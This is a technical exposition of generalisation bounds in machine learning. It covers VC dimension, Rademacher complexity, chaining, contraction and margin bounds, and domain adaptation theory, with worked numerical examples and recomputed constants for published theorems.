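A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. One-directional thresholds have d = 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label two points (+, −). Intervals on the line have d = 2, since no interval produces (+, −, +), and half-spaces in k dimensions have d = k + 1. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives the example of classifiers based on sin(ωx),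 which have one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

Sauer's lemma connects the two measures. If H has VC dimension d, then

Π_H(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points from m, and the second inequality requires m ≥ d ≥ 1. The proof removes the last point, x_m. Every labelling of the other m − 1 points extends to x_m in one way or in two, so the total is the number of labellings of the m − 1 points plus the number that extend both ways. If the labellings of the second kind shatter some set, then H shatters that set together with x_m, so their VC dimension is at most d − 1. Induction on m and the rule C(m−1, i) + C(m−1, i−1) = C(m, i) complete the argument.

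With Massart's lemma, this gives R̂_S(H) ≤ √(2d ln(em/d)/m). For thresholds the bound is 0.045, slightly above the 0.043 from the exact count, because (em/d)^d overstates that count. For half-spaces in ten dimensions it is 0.131. We can calculate in advance that about 105,000 examples are enough for the complexity and confidence terms for these half-spaces to total 0.05 at δ = 0.05.

*Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* also quotes a bound that others derived directly from the growth function, and says it differs only by constants from the bound obtained through Massart's lemma. The difference is considerable for thresholds at m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, where the direct bound adds 0.111 to the training error and the one from Massart's lemma adds 0.057.

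### The gap for thresholds, and chaining

The exact complexity of thresholds is 0.016, so Massart's lemma overstates it by a factor of 2.7. The lemma is loose here because it adds up the exponentials as if the labellings were unrelated. Neighbouring thresholds differ at a single sample point, so their sums are almost equal and reach high values together. If the 10,001 sums were independent, their average maximum would be about 0.039, and the lemma would be close to exact.

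Chaining takes this into account by reaching each labelling through a series of approximations. Round the position of the cut down to a multiple of 5,000 points, then of 2,500, then of 1,250, and so on. Step k either leaves the cut where it is or moves it past one of 2^(k−1) blocks of m/2^k points. Such a move changes that many labels by 2, so the difference vector has length 2√(m/2^k), and Massart's lemma limits the step's contribution to

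(2/√m) √(2 ln(2^(k−1) + 1) / 2^k).

The logarithm grows in proportion to k, while the denominator doubles with every step, so the contributions sum to about 9/√m however large m is. This bound has no √(ln m) factor, but at m = 10,000 it is 0.09, twice the value from a single use of the lemma. Chaining gives a smaller bound only above about 4 × 10¹⁷ examples.

Dudley's theorem does the same for general classes. Let N(ε) be the number of functions necessary to approximate every member of F to within ε, in root mean square over the sample. The form given by Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, is

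R̂_S(F) ≤ inf over α ≥ 0 of [ 4α + 12 ∫ √(ln N(ε)/m) dε ],

with the integral running from α upwards. Sonoda and colleagues verified a version in Lean whose integral stops at half the largest root-mean-square size of any function in the class. For thresholds it gives about 0.12.

Rebeschini, in *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining*, says that the benefit of chaining for classification is that it removes the factor ln(em/d). Bartlett and Mendelson combined Dudley's bound with a theorem of Haussler on covering numbers to get a complexity of order √(d/m), with an unspecified constant. This order cannot be improved, because for d > 1 and any learning algorithm, *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* constructs a distribution on which the algorithm's true error exceeds the best in H by more than √(d/(320m)) with probability at least 1/64. For half-spaces in ten dimensions,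 this lower limit is 0.002, so the constants leave a wide gap between it and the upper bound of 0.131.

### Scores and the contraction lemma

Many classifiers compute a real-valued score f(x) and predict its sign. In a weighted vote, for example, f is an average of simple classifiers with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The scores may have low complexity even when their signs do not. If thresholds and their reversed versions both vote, the scores have complexity 0.020 at m = 10,000, but their signs can match any labelling of distinct points. (With one-directional thresholds alone, every score increases with x, so its sign is just another threshold.)

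The contraction lemma carries a limit from the scores to a loss. A function φ is L-Lipschitz if |φ(u) − φ(v)| ≤ L|u − v| for all u and v. If each φᵢ is L-Lipschitz, then

E_σ[ sup_f Σᵢ σᵢφᵢ(f(xᵢ)) ] ≤ L · E_σ[ sup_f Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ) ].

Sutherland proves this one coordinate at a time. Fix all signs except σ₁, and let a(f) be the rest of the sum. Averaging over σ₁ gives half the supremum, over pairs f and f′, of

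φ₁(f(x₁)) − φ₁(f′(x₁)) + a(f) + a(f′).

The first difference is at most L|f(x₁) − f′(x₁)|. Exchanging f and f′ leaves a(f) + a(f′) unchanged, so the supremum is the same without the absolute value. The result is the average over σ₁ with Lf(x₁) in place of φ₁(f(x₁)). Repeating the step for each coordinate proves the lemma.

The lemma does not apply to the 0-1 loss of a thresholded score. Scores on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close, such as −0.001 and 0.001, but one gives a mistake and the other does not, so no finite L works. A cleverer proof would not help, because dividing every score by 1,000 divides the complexity of F by 1,000 but leaves all the predicted labels unchanged. The complexity of F alone therefore cannot bound the classification error.

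### Margin loss and the margin bound

The margin of f on an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the sign is correct and large when the score is far from zero. The margin loss, also called the ramp loss, replaces the jump with a slope of width ρ:

Φ_ρ(u) = 1 for u ≤ 0, 1 − u/ρ for 0 < u < ρ, and 0 for u ≥ ρ.

MLweb's *Error bounds for binary classification based on Rademacher averages* identifies the two properties that the proof uses: this loss is never below the 0-1 loss, and it is Lipschitz, here with constant 1/ρ. The true error of sign(f) is therefore at most the mean of Φ_ρ(y·f(x)). Applying the general bound to these losses adds twice their complexity, and contraction limits that complexity to (1/ρ)R̂_S(F). The labels drop out as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

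P[y·f(x) ≤ 0] ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ Φ_ρ(yᵢf(xᵢ)) + (2/ρ)R̂_S(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

With R_m(F) in place of R̂_S(F), the last term becomes √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). The first term is at most the fraction of the sample with margin below ρ.

Suppose a vote over thresholds in both directions has a margin of at least 0.5 on 95% of the 10,000 points. The bound limits its true error to 0.05 + 0.079 + 0.012, or 14.1%. A bound based only on the signs of such votes would be useless, because their complexity is 1. The margin helps because the score of such a vote can rise and fall by at most 2 in total along the line, and moving between 0.5 and −0.5 requires a change of 1. The label can therefore change at most twice among points with margin 0.5 or more.

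The value of ρ must not depend on the sample, unless the bound covers every candidate value. Listing ten values of ρ in advance and giving each a tenth of δ raises the confidence term from 0.012 to 0.016. *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers* (Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002) covers all ρ in (0, 1] by applying the bound at ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Rounding ρ down to the next value on this list at most doubles the complexity term, and dividing δ among the values adds a term of order √(ln ln(1/ρ)/m). The paper's bound for a fixed ρ, like Bartlett and Mendelson's, has 4/ρ where the one above has 2/ρ, because both papers define complexity with an absolute value, which adds a factor of 2 to the contraction lemma.

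### Linear scores

Let F contain the scores f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ Λ, and let every input satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ r. For fixed signs, the best w points in the direction of Σ σᵢxᵢ, so

R̂_S(F) = (Λ/m) E‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ (Λ/m) √(E‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖²) = (Λ/m) √(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ rΛ/√m.

The second equality holds because σᵢσⱼ averages to zero when i ≠ j, so the cross terms vanish. The first inequality loses at most a factor of √2. For unbounded inputs, such as Gaussian ones, Sutherland replaces r with the square root of the mean of ‖x‖², and the resulting formula bounds the expected complexity.

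With r = Λ = 1 and m = 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.01. A margin of 0.25 gives a complexity term of 0.08, and a margin of 0.1 gives 0.2. The number of input dimensions does not appear in this formula, whereas the VC formula rises from 0.131 in ten dimensions to 0.81 in a thousand. The complexity term depends on r, Λ and ρ only through the ratio rΛ/ρ, so multiplying all the weights by ten does not reduce the term.

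Limiting the sum of the absolute weights suits inputs with many features. If that sum is at most W and each of k features lies between −X and X, Massart's lemma applied to the k features and their negatives gives WX√(2 ln(2k)/m). For W = X = 1 and a thousand features, this is 0.039. The earlier formula would give 0.316, because such inputs can have length √1000. Sonoda and colleagues verified both formulas.

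Kernel methods use linear scores in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions, where the kernel value k(x, x) is the squared length of x. Bartlett and Mendelson's bound on the empirical complexity, in the convention used here, is (Λ/m)√(Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ)). Their margin theorem for kernels then adds (8/ρ + 1)√(ln(4/δ)/(2m)) to account for estimating the expected complexity from the sample. If k(x, x) = 1 for every input, as with a Gaussian kernel, this term is unnecessary because the formula already bounds the expected complexity. With Λ = 1 and ρ = 0.25, dropping the term and using the sharper contraction lemma together reduce the total added to the margin loss from 0.65 to 0.09.

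### Classes built from simpler ones

A few rules give the complexity of a composite class from its parts. Multiplying every function in a class by c multiplies its complexity by |c|. If f ranges over one class and g over another, the complexity of the class of all sums f + g is the sum of the two classes' complexities. Adding all weighted averages of a class's functions to the class leaves its complexity unchanged.

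For classifiers with labels ±1, "h and g" is the smaller of the two outputs, (h + g − |h − g|)/2. The absolute value is 1-Lipschitz, so contraction applies to |h − g| (this step also bounds disagreements between classifiers). The complexity of the class of all "h and g" is therefore at most the sum of the complexities of the classes containing h and g, and the same holds for "or". An interval is the overlap of a threshold and a reversed threshold, so the complexity of intervals is at most 0.032 at m = 10,000. Counting the labellings by intervals and applying Massart's lemma gives a bound of 0.060. The true value is about 0.025.

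Bartlett and Mendelson show that, for any fixed Boolean function of k classifiers, the Gaussian complexity of the combination is at most twice the sum of the Gaussian complexities of the k classes. Gaussian complexity replaces the random signs with standard normal variables, and converting between it and Rademacher complexity can introduce a factor of order ln m. Counting labellings gives another bound. The number of labellings the combination can produce is at most the product of the numbers for the k classes, so a combination of ten thresholds has Rademacher complexity at most 0.136.

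Their bound for decision trees makes use of how the data fall among the leaves. It writes the tree as a weighted vote of its leaves and applies the ramp loss. To the training error it adds

Σ over leaves of min(share, c·D·G),

and a confidence term, where "share" is the fraction of the sample that reaches the leaf and gets the correct label. D is the depth, G is the Gaussian complexity of the node decisions, and c is an unspecified constant. Suppose c·D·G were 0.03. A tree with four leaves holding 22% of the sample each and sixteen holding 0.5% each would then pay 4 × 0.03 + 16 × 0.005 = 0.2 instead of 20 × 0.03 = 0.6.

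Repeated composition gives bounds for neural networks that depend on the sizes of the weights, not on their number. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's bound has a factor of order (AL)^l for l layers, where A is an upper limit on the sum of absolute weights into each neuron and L is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function. Bartlett's earlier bound has the factor (AL)^(l(l+1)/2). With AL = 2 and five layers, these factors are 32 and 32,768.

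### Tight margin bounds

The margin bound has the same complexity term whether 5% or 50% of the sample falls below the margin. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, observe that the Rademacher bound has the best possible order when the fraction below the margin is a constant, and they prove a bound for half-spaces that has the best order for smaller fractions too.

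In November 2025 they extended the method to votes over a finite set of N classifiers, in Larsen and Schalburg's *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*. Let q be the fraction of the sample with margin at most θ. For some constant c and every m ≥ c, with probability at least 1 − δ, all votes and all θ between √(e ln N/m) and 1 satisfy

true error ≤ q + c[ √(q(ln(e/q) ln N/(θ²m) + ln(e/δ)/m)) + ln(θ²m/ln N) ln N/(θ²m) + ln(e/δ)/m ].

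An earlier lower bound has the same form, so only the constant can improve, except possibly when m is exponentially large in a power of N. Gao and Zhou's previous best bound had ln m in place of ln(e/q). At m = 10,000 and q = 0.05, the change reduces the leading part of the square root by about a third.

The proof replaces the vote with a plain average of a few classifiers drawn at random according to their weights. Earlier proofs bounded the resulting errors separately on the sample and on the distribution. Larsen and Schalburg bound the difference between the two errors, using the contraction lemma and Massart's lemma, and can therefore draw fewer classifiers.

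The theorem does not specify c, so it gives no numerical guarantee. With N = 1,000, θ = 0.5, q = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.041. The ordinary margin bound with Massart's lemma adds 0.161, so the new bound is smaller only if c is below about 4. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) gives the best upper bound for votes over an infinite class of VC dimension d, but that bound still exceeds the lower bound by logarithmic factors.

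### Graph networks and expressive power

Sometimes the architecture limits the complexity because it cannot tell certain inputs apart. A message-passing graph network repeatedly updates each node from its neighbours. The Weisfeiler–Leman test does the same with colours, and two graphs that end with the same collection of node colours always receive the same output. Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, call this collection the colour of the graph. If a sample of m graphs contains p graph colours and the outputs lie between −1 and 1, they prove that

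R̂_S(F) ≤ √(p/m).

At best, the network matches the majority sign within each colour. A colour with n_j graphs then contributes at most E|sum of n_j signs| ≤ √n_j, and these square roots add up to at most √(pm). Dividing by m gives a limit of √(p/m). With 10,000 graphs, this is 0.1 for 100 colours and 1 if every graph has its own colour. The sign of the output is also constant on each colour, so the same limit holds for the classifiers without a margin.

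Carrasco and colleagues also show that if the number of graphs of each colour j changes by at most ε_j between two samples, the complexity changes by at most Σ ε_j/m. More expressive architectures distinguish more graphs, which raises p and therefore the upper limit √(p/m). They present this as an explanation of why expressive networks generalise worse, but they compare only upper limits and report no experiments. A network that distinguishes more graphs may not be able to give them every combination of labels, so its actual complexity may be far below √(p/m).

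### Comparing the routes

The values below are for m = 10,000.

| Route | What it needs | Example | How loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | exact error minimisation | 0.016, thresholds | exact, apart from sampling error |
| Massart's lemma | number of labellings | 0.043, thresholds | 2.7 times the exact value, growing as √(ln m) |
| VC dimension | d and m | 0.045, thresholds | slightly more than Massart's lemma |
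| Chaining | covering numbers at every scale | 0.09 to 0.12, thresholds | correct order in m, large constants |
| Sum over parts | complexity of each part | 0.032, intervals | 1.3 times the exact value |
| Norms and a margin | limits on weights and inputs, mostly large margins | 0.08, for rΛ = 1 and ρ = 0.25 | at most √2 in the norm step with actual input lengths; more if many margins are small |
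| Number of groups | groups of inputs that always share an output | 0.1, for 100 groups | about 1.25 times the exact value if groups are large, equal in size and freely labelled |

The formulas that bound R̂_S(H) hold on every sample, so one can compute several and use the smallest without dividing δ. But a margin bound and a bound for the 0-1 loss can each fail on a different set of samples, so one must divide δ between them to choose after seeing the data.

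## Extending the guarantee from a source to a target distribution

Every bound so far assumes that new examples come from the distribution that produced the labelled sample, but often they come from a different one. A company may train a spam filter on mail labelled by its current users and then install it for a new user, whose mail is different and who has labelled none of it. The labels come from a source distribution, but the classifier has to work on a target distribution, which supplies only unlabelled inputs. Machine learning researchers call this problem domain adaptation.

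In the running example, the source sample S contains m = 10,000 labelled points. The target sample T contains n = 2,000 unlabelled points, drawn independently of S. R_src(h) and R_tgt(h) are the true errors of h under the source and target distributions. The training error R̂(h), measured on S, estimates R_src(h), but bounding R_tgt(h) requires a link between the two distributions.

### Source error, discrepancy and joint error

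Disagreement between classifiers can serve as the link, because measuring it takes no labels. Let d_src(h, h′) be the probability that h and h′ give different labels to an input from the source, and d_tgt(h, h′) the same probability for the target. The discrepancy is the largest difference between the two:

disc = sup over h, h′ in H of |d_tgt(h, h′) − d_src(h, h′)|.

The 0-1 loss obeys a triangle inequality. If h is wrong on an example, then either h disagrees with some other classifier h* there or h* is wrong too. And if h and h* disagree, one of them is wrong. For any h* in H, therefore,

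R_tgt(h) ≤ R_tgt(h*) + d_tgt(h, h*)
≤ R_tgt(h*) + d_src(h, h*) + disc
≤ R_tgt(h*) + R_src(h*) + R_src(h) + disc.

The left-hand side does not involve h*, so we can choose the h* that makes the sum R_src(h*) + R_tgt(h*) smallest. This smallest sum is the joint error λ, and the result is

R_tgt(h) ≤ R_src(h) + disc + λ for every h in H.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove the bound this way in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). They write the discrepancy as ½d_HΔH, where HΔH is their name for the disagreement class D, the set of functions x ↦ 1[h(x) ≠ h′(x)].

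A simpler bound uses the L1 distance, which is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any measurable set. That distance is usually too large, and nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Suppose the source is uniform on the 500 even multiples of 0.001 from 0 to 0.998, and the target is uniform on the 500 odd multiples from 0.001 to 0.999. The two have no inputs in common, so the L1 distance is 2, its maximum. But two thresholds disagree only on an interval, and because the source and target points alternate, the two probabilities of an interval differ by at most 0.002, which is therefore the discrepancy for thresholds.

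A richer class H can raise the discrepancy between the same two distributions. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, illustrate this with intermixed source and target samples that a linear classifier fails to tell apart but a nonlinear one separates fairly well. Enlarging H can also lower λ, because it adds candidates for h*, so the best size of H balances a lower λ against a higher discrepancy.

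The proof uses the discrepancy only as an upper limit on d_tgt − d_src. The derivation in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) also contains only the target-minus-source difference. If H contains the negative of each of its classifiers, the largest target-minus-source and source-minus-target differences are equal, because h and −h′ disagree exactly where h and h′ agree. A class of one-directional thresholds does not contain these negatives, and its largest target-minus-source difference can be much smaller than disc. For example, let the source be uniform on [0.25, 0.75] and the target uniform on [0, 1]. The interval [0.25, 0.75] has source probability 1 and target probability 0.5, so disc is 0.5. But no interval has a target probability more than 0.25 above its source probability, so the bound only has to add 0.25.

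### Replacing each term by its sample version

The source error is a one-distribution problem, so the empirical-complexity bound applies: R_src(h) exceeds R̂(h) by at most R̂_S(H) plus a confidence term.

For the discrepancy, let d_S(h, h′) and d_T(h, h′) be the fractions of the two samples on which h and h′ disagree, and let disc(S, T) be the largest value of |d_T(h, h′) − d_S(h, h′)|. Going from one distribution to the other through the samples gives

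d_tgt − d_src = (d_tgt − d_T) + (d_T − d_S) + (d_S − d_src).

The middle difference is at most disc(S, T). The first difference is a true mean minus a sample mean for a function in D. Functions in D take values between 0 and 1, so this difference is at most 2R̂_T(D) plus a confidence term that depends on n. The last difference is a sample mean minus a true mean, and by the same argument it is at most 2R̂_S(D) plus a confidence term that depends on m.

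The complexity of D is at most that of H. With labels ±1, each function 1[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] in D equals ½|h(x) − h′(x)|. The differences h − h′ have complexity at most 2R̂_S(H), and by the contraction lemma taking absolute values does not increase this, so halving gives R̂_S(D) ≤ R̂_S(H). R̂_S(D) is also at least ½R̂_S(H), because the functions in D with a fixed h′ form a loss class with h′ in place of the true label, and that class has complexity ½R̂_S(H).

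Putting the pieces together, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R_tgt(h) ≤ R̂(h) + disc(S, T) + R̂_S(H) + 2R̂_S(D) + 2R̂_T(D) + C + λ,

where C stands for the combined confidence terms. Everything on the right except λ depends only on the samples, H and δ. Computing disc(S, T) exactly is easy for thresholds but hard for many richer classes.

### Two ways to combine the confidence terms

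Three statements have to hold at once: one about source errors, one about source disagreements and one about target disagreements. Giving each a failure probability of δ/3 yields

C = 6√(ln(6/δ)/(2m)) + 3√(ln(6/δ)/(2n)).

The source sample appears in two of the statements, which doubles its constant from 3 to 6.

Alternatively, McDiarmid's inequality can handle all the fluctuations in a single step. Take the three largest deviations, subtract from each its complexity term, and add up the results. The sum has mean at most zero. Replacing one source example changes it by at most 3/m through the source errors and 3/m through the source disagreements, or 6/m in total. Replacing one target example changes it by at most 3/n. The squares of these limits, summed over all m + n examples, come to 36/m + 9/n, so

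C = √((36/m + 9/n) ln(1/δ)/2).

This is always smaller than the first version, because the square root of a sum of squares is at most the sum of the unsquared terms, and because δ is not split. It requires S and T to be independent. If some patients contributed records to both the source and the target sample, the single-step method would fail, but the first method would still work as long as the examples within each sample were independent.

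The averaging argument that lowered the one-sample constant from 3 to 2 also works here. It reduces the changes to 4/m and 2/n, so 36/m + 9/n becomes 16/m + 4/n.

### The threshold example

Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, so for this class D consists of the indicators of intervals. For a given pattern of signs, the best interval is the stretch of points over which the running sum of the signs rises most. The largest rise of a random walk of m steps averages about √(πm/2), which gives

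R̂_S(D) ≈ √(π/2)/√m ≈ 1.25/√m.

This is 0.0125 for the 10,000 source points and 0.0280 for the 2,000 target points. The upper limits from contraction are 0.0159 and 0.0352. The three complexity terms in the bound are then 0.016, 0.025 and 0.056, a total of 0.097. With δ = 0.05, the amount added to the training error, before the discrepancy and λ, depends on the treatment of confidence:

| Method | Confidence term | Total added |
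|---|---|---|
| Three events at δ/3 | 0.197 | 0.29 |
| One step, changes of 6/m and 3/n | 0.110 | 0.21 |
| One step, changes of 4/m and 2/n | 0.073 | 0.17 |
| One step, expected complexities | 0.037 | 0.13 |

For thresholds, the complexity of D, like that of H, is the same on every sample of distinct points, so the last row is available.

In the first row, the target sample accounts for 0.160 of the total and the source sample for 0.134. The source sample contributes less because it is five times as large, even though it appears in two of the three statements. The two contributions would be equal with about 2,900 target points. The next table applies the second row's method to other sample sizes.

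| Source points m | Target points n | Total added |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.207 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.182 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.174 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.148 |
| unlimited | 2,000 | 0.138 |
| 10,000 | unlimited | 0.114 |

Two thousand more unlabelled target points lower the bound further than ten thousand more labelled source points, and they usually cost far less.

The empirical discrepancy is added to these totals, and it is positive even without any shift. If the source and target distributions are identical and continuous, disc(S, T) for thresholds averages about √(π/2) × √(1/m + 1/n), or 0.031 at these sample sizes. A measured discrepancy of 0.03 is therefore not evidence that the distributions differ.

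### A shorter route through the samples

Applying the triangle inequality on the source sample lowers the 0.21 to 0.12 by removing two terms. These terms cover source errors and source disagreements for all of H. The proof needed them because it applied the inequality to the distributions before moving to the samples.

Let h* be the classifier that attains λ. Nobody knows which one it is, but it depends only on the two distributions, so it is fixed before anyone draws the samples. As before, R_tgt(h) ≤ R_tgt(h*) + d_tgt(h, h*). The next step moves to the target sample. With h* fixed, the functions 1[h(x) ≠ h*(x)] form a loss class in which h* supplies the labels, so the allowance is R̂_T(H) instead of 2R̂_T(D). On the samples,

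d_T(h, h*) ≤ d_S(h, h*) + disc(S, T) ≤ R̂(h) + R̂(h*) + disc(S, T).

Only R̂(h*) remains, and it is the training error of a single fixed classifier, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough to compare it with R_src(h*). The result is

R_tgt(h) ≤ R̂(h) + disc(S, T) + R̂_T(H) + C′ + λ,

where one application of McDiarmid's inequality, with changes of 1/m and 3/n, gives C′ = √((1/m + 9/n) ln(1/δ)/2). For thresholds, the complexity and confidence terms add 0.035 + 0.083 = 0.118, compared with 0.207 by the longer route. If the known expected complexity replaces the empirical one, C′ becomes √((1/m + 1/n) ln(1/δ)/2) and the total falls to 0.065, of which the target sample alone would contribute 0.063.

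Suppose the chosen threshold misclassifies 5% of the source sample and the measured discrepancy is 0.03. The longer route, with a single confidence step, limits the threshold's target error to 28.7% + λ. The shorter route with the known complexity limits it to 14.5% + λ.

### Two published bounds

Ben-David and colleagues estimate the discrepancy from m′ unlabelled inputs from each distribution and use the VC dimension d of H. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

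R_tgt(h) ≤ R_src(h) + ½d̂_HΔH + 4√((2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′) + λ,

where ½d̂_HΔH is the empirical discrepancy. For thresholds with m′ = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.40. Half of that would do. The lemma behind it limits the error in d_HΔH, which is twice the discrepancy, and the theorem halves the divergence without halving the allowance.

The theorem also contains the true source error, which still has to be bounded. Wang (2018), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Transfer Learning*, gives a version that uses the training error and a second VC term instead. With 10,000 labelled points, the two VC terms in this version add up to 0.49.

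Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the discrepancy under that name, extended it to losses other than the 0-1 loss, and replaced the VC terms with Rademacher complexities. They also proved a bound with a different structure. Let h_src and h_tgt be the classifiers in H with the lowest true error on the source and on the target. Their Theorem 8 states that

R_tgt(h) ≤ R_tgt(h_tgt) + d_src(h, h_src) + disc + d_src(h_src, h_tgt).

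To prove it, compare h with h_tgt on the target, move that disagreement to the source at the cost of disc, and then go from h to h_tgt by way of h_src. (The printed proof goes through h_src first. It arrives at d_tgt(h_src, h_tgt), the disagreement under the target distribution, where the theorem has the source. Both versions are true.)

Which bound is smaller depends on the problem. The table compares them for three problems with threshold classifiers, assuming that there is no sampling error and that training has found h_src exactly.

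| Problem | True target error | Ben-David and colleagues | Mansour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift; noise flips 10% of the labels | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Source uniform on [0, 1], target uniform on [0.5, 1]; both labelled by the threshold 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Source uniform on [0, 1], labelled by the threshold 0.25; target 99% on [0.5, 1] and 1% on [0.25, 0.5], uniform on each, labelled by the threshold 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

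In the first problem, λ is 0.20, because the best threshold errs on 10% of each distribution. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues counts the same noise three times: once in R_src(h) and twice in λ. More generally, if one classifier is the best in H for both distributions, Theorem 8 is never the larger of the two. Mansour and colleagues illustrate the factor of 3 with a class that contains a single classifier. (They say that the other bound exceeds three times the target error when the source error is the smaller of the two errors. It does so when the source error is the larger.)

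In the third problem, the joint error gives the smaller term. The best target threshold is 0.5, but using 0.25 instead raises the target error by only 0.01, so λ is 0.01. Theorem 8 instead uses the disagreement between these two thresholds under the source, which is 0.25, even though their target errors are nearly equal.

Theorem 8 is also harder to use in practice because it leaves three quantities unknown after sampling, while the bound with λ leaves one. The three are the lowest target error, the disagreement between h and h_src, and the disagreement between h_src and h_tgt. We cannot compute even the fraction d_S(h, h_src) from the source sample, because h_src is unknown.

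### Recomputing the constants of Theorem 9

Theorem 9 of Mansour and colleagues is the sample version of Theorem 8 for the 0-1 loss. Besides the empirical discrepancy and the unknown quantities, it adds

(4q + ½)R̂_S(H) + 4qR̂_T(H) + 4√(ln(8/δ)/(2m)) + 3√(ln(8/δ)/(2n)).

The q is left over from an earlier corollary about the losses |y − y′|^q and has no meaning for the 0-1 loss. With labels 0 and 1, the case q = 1 is the 0-1 loss, so the coefficients should be 4½ and 4, as Wang prints them.

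Their definition of complexity uses a factor of 2/m, an absolute value, and labels 0 and 1. The effects of the factor and the labels cancel, so the definition differs from the one used here only in the absolute value. For thresholds, the absolute value raises the complexities from 0.016 and 0.035 to 0.025 and 0.056. Theorem 9 then adds 0.34 for complexity and 0.17 for confidence, or 0.51 in total.

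The coefficients of 4 are also larger than necessary. Mansour and colleagues note that a better constant in the contraction lemma reduces each to 2. But the ½ is too small. It comes from their Theorem 14, which bounds d_src(h, h_src) by its sample value plus ½R̂_S(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). The ½ is correct for labels ±1 with the factor 2/m, but for labels 0 and 1 the coefficient has to be 1.

A variant of the finite-set classifiers shows that the printed inequality can fail. Suppose every source label is negative and the inputs are uniform over a region. Let H contain h_src, which is negative everywhere, and every classifier that is negative on some finite set and positive elsewhere. One of these classifiers is negative on exactly the sample points. It agrees with h_src on the whole sample, but their true disagreement is 1 because a new input almost surely falls outside the sample. The printed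 limit at m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 is about 0.52.

With both corrections, the coefficients become 2 + 1 = 3 for the source and 2 for the target. Keeping the complexity of D instead of bounding it by that of H gives R̂_S(H) + 2R̂_S(D) + 2R̂_T(D), as in the combined bound above. The confidence term also needs correcting, because Theorem 14 combines an empirical complexity with the confidence term for the expected complexity. Three separate events require a constant of 6 for the source sample, not 4. Theorem 9 with q = 1 is still true, because its complexity coefficients are larger than necessary and the single step with changes of 4/m and 2/n always gives a smaller confidence term than the printed one. For thresholds, the recomputed total is 0.21 or 0.17, depending on the version of the single step, instead of 0.51.

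### Why unlabelled data cannot determine the joint error

λ depends on the target labels, and the samples contain none. Suppose that each input has two parts, a test score u and a flag v equal to +1 or −1, and that H contains the thresholds on u. The score is uniform on [−1, 1] in both distributions. All source inputs have v = +1 and all target inputs have v = −1. A positive score means a positive label when v is +1 and a negative label when v is −1, as when one clinic records a scale in reverse.

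The threshold at zero has no source error but misclassifies every target example. The discrepancy is zero because the classifiers in H use only the score. For any threshold t between −1 and 1, the source error is |t|/2 and the target error is 1 − |t|/2. These sum to 1, so λ = 1. For the threshold at zero, the bound is correct and exactly tight, but only because λ accounts for all of the target error.

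Suppose the flag has no effect, so a positive score always means a positive label. The source sample and the unlabelled target sample look the same as before, but λ is 0. Any formula computed from these samples gives the same value in both cases, so it can be a reliable upper limit on λ only if that value is at least 1.

In both cases the source and the target share a single labelling rule. Covariate shift, the assumption that the probability of each label given the input stays the same, is therefore not enough to guarantee a low target error. Zhao (2026) states the general result in *From Approximation to Emergence*. If some region of inputs has zero probability under the source and positive probability under the target, two labelling rules can be opposite on that region and identical elsewhere. Both rules give the same source data, so no learner that relies on those data can guarantee a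 low target error for both.

The source labels give a lower limit on λ, because λ is at least the lowest source error in H. If the best threshold misclassifies 5% of the 10,000 source points, the expected-complexity bound in the reverse direction shows that λ is at least 0.022, with 95% confidence. An upper limit requires labelled target data or an assumption about how the two domains are related.

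A large λ makes the bound uninformative, but it does not show that a classifier trained only on the source will do badly on the target. Ben-David and colleagues go further than the inequality when they conclude that one cannot hope to find a good target classifier this way when λ is large. Suppose that the source and target have the same inputs and the same underlying threshold, but noise flips 30% of the source labels and none of the target labels. Then λ is 0.3 and the bound on the correct threshold's target error is 0.6, yet training on a large source sample finds a threshold close to the correct one, with almost no target error.

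Several papers replace λ with another quantity. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) starts from the labelled discrepancy, the largest value of R_tgt(h) − R_src(h) over classifiers h. This is exactly what a bound has to add to the source error, and the triangle-inequality proof shows that it is at most disc + λ. Estimating it requires target labels, so where these are scarce the paper uses an upper bound based on the unlabelled discrepancy.

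*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* describes a bound that replaces λ with the cross-domain error, which is the smaller of the source labelling rule's error on the target and the target rule's error on the source. If both rules belong to H, each is a candidate for h*, so λ is never larger than the cross-domain error and replacing it brings no improvement.

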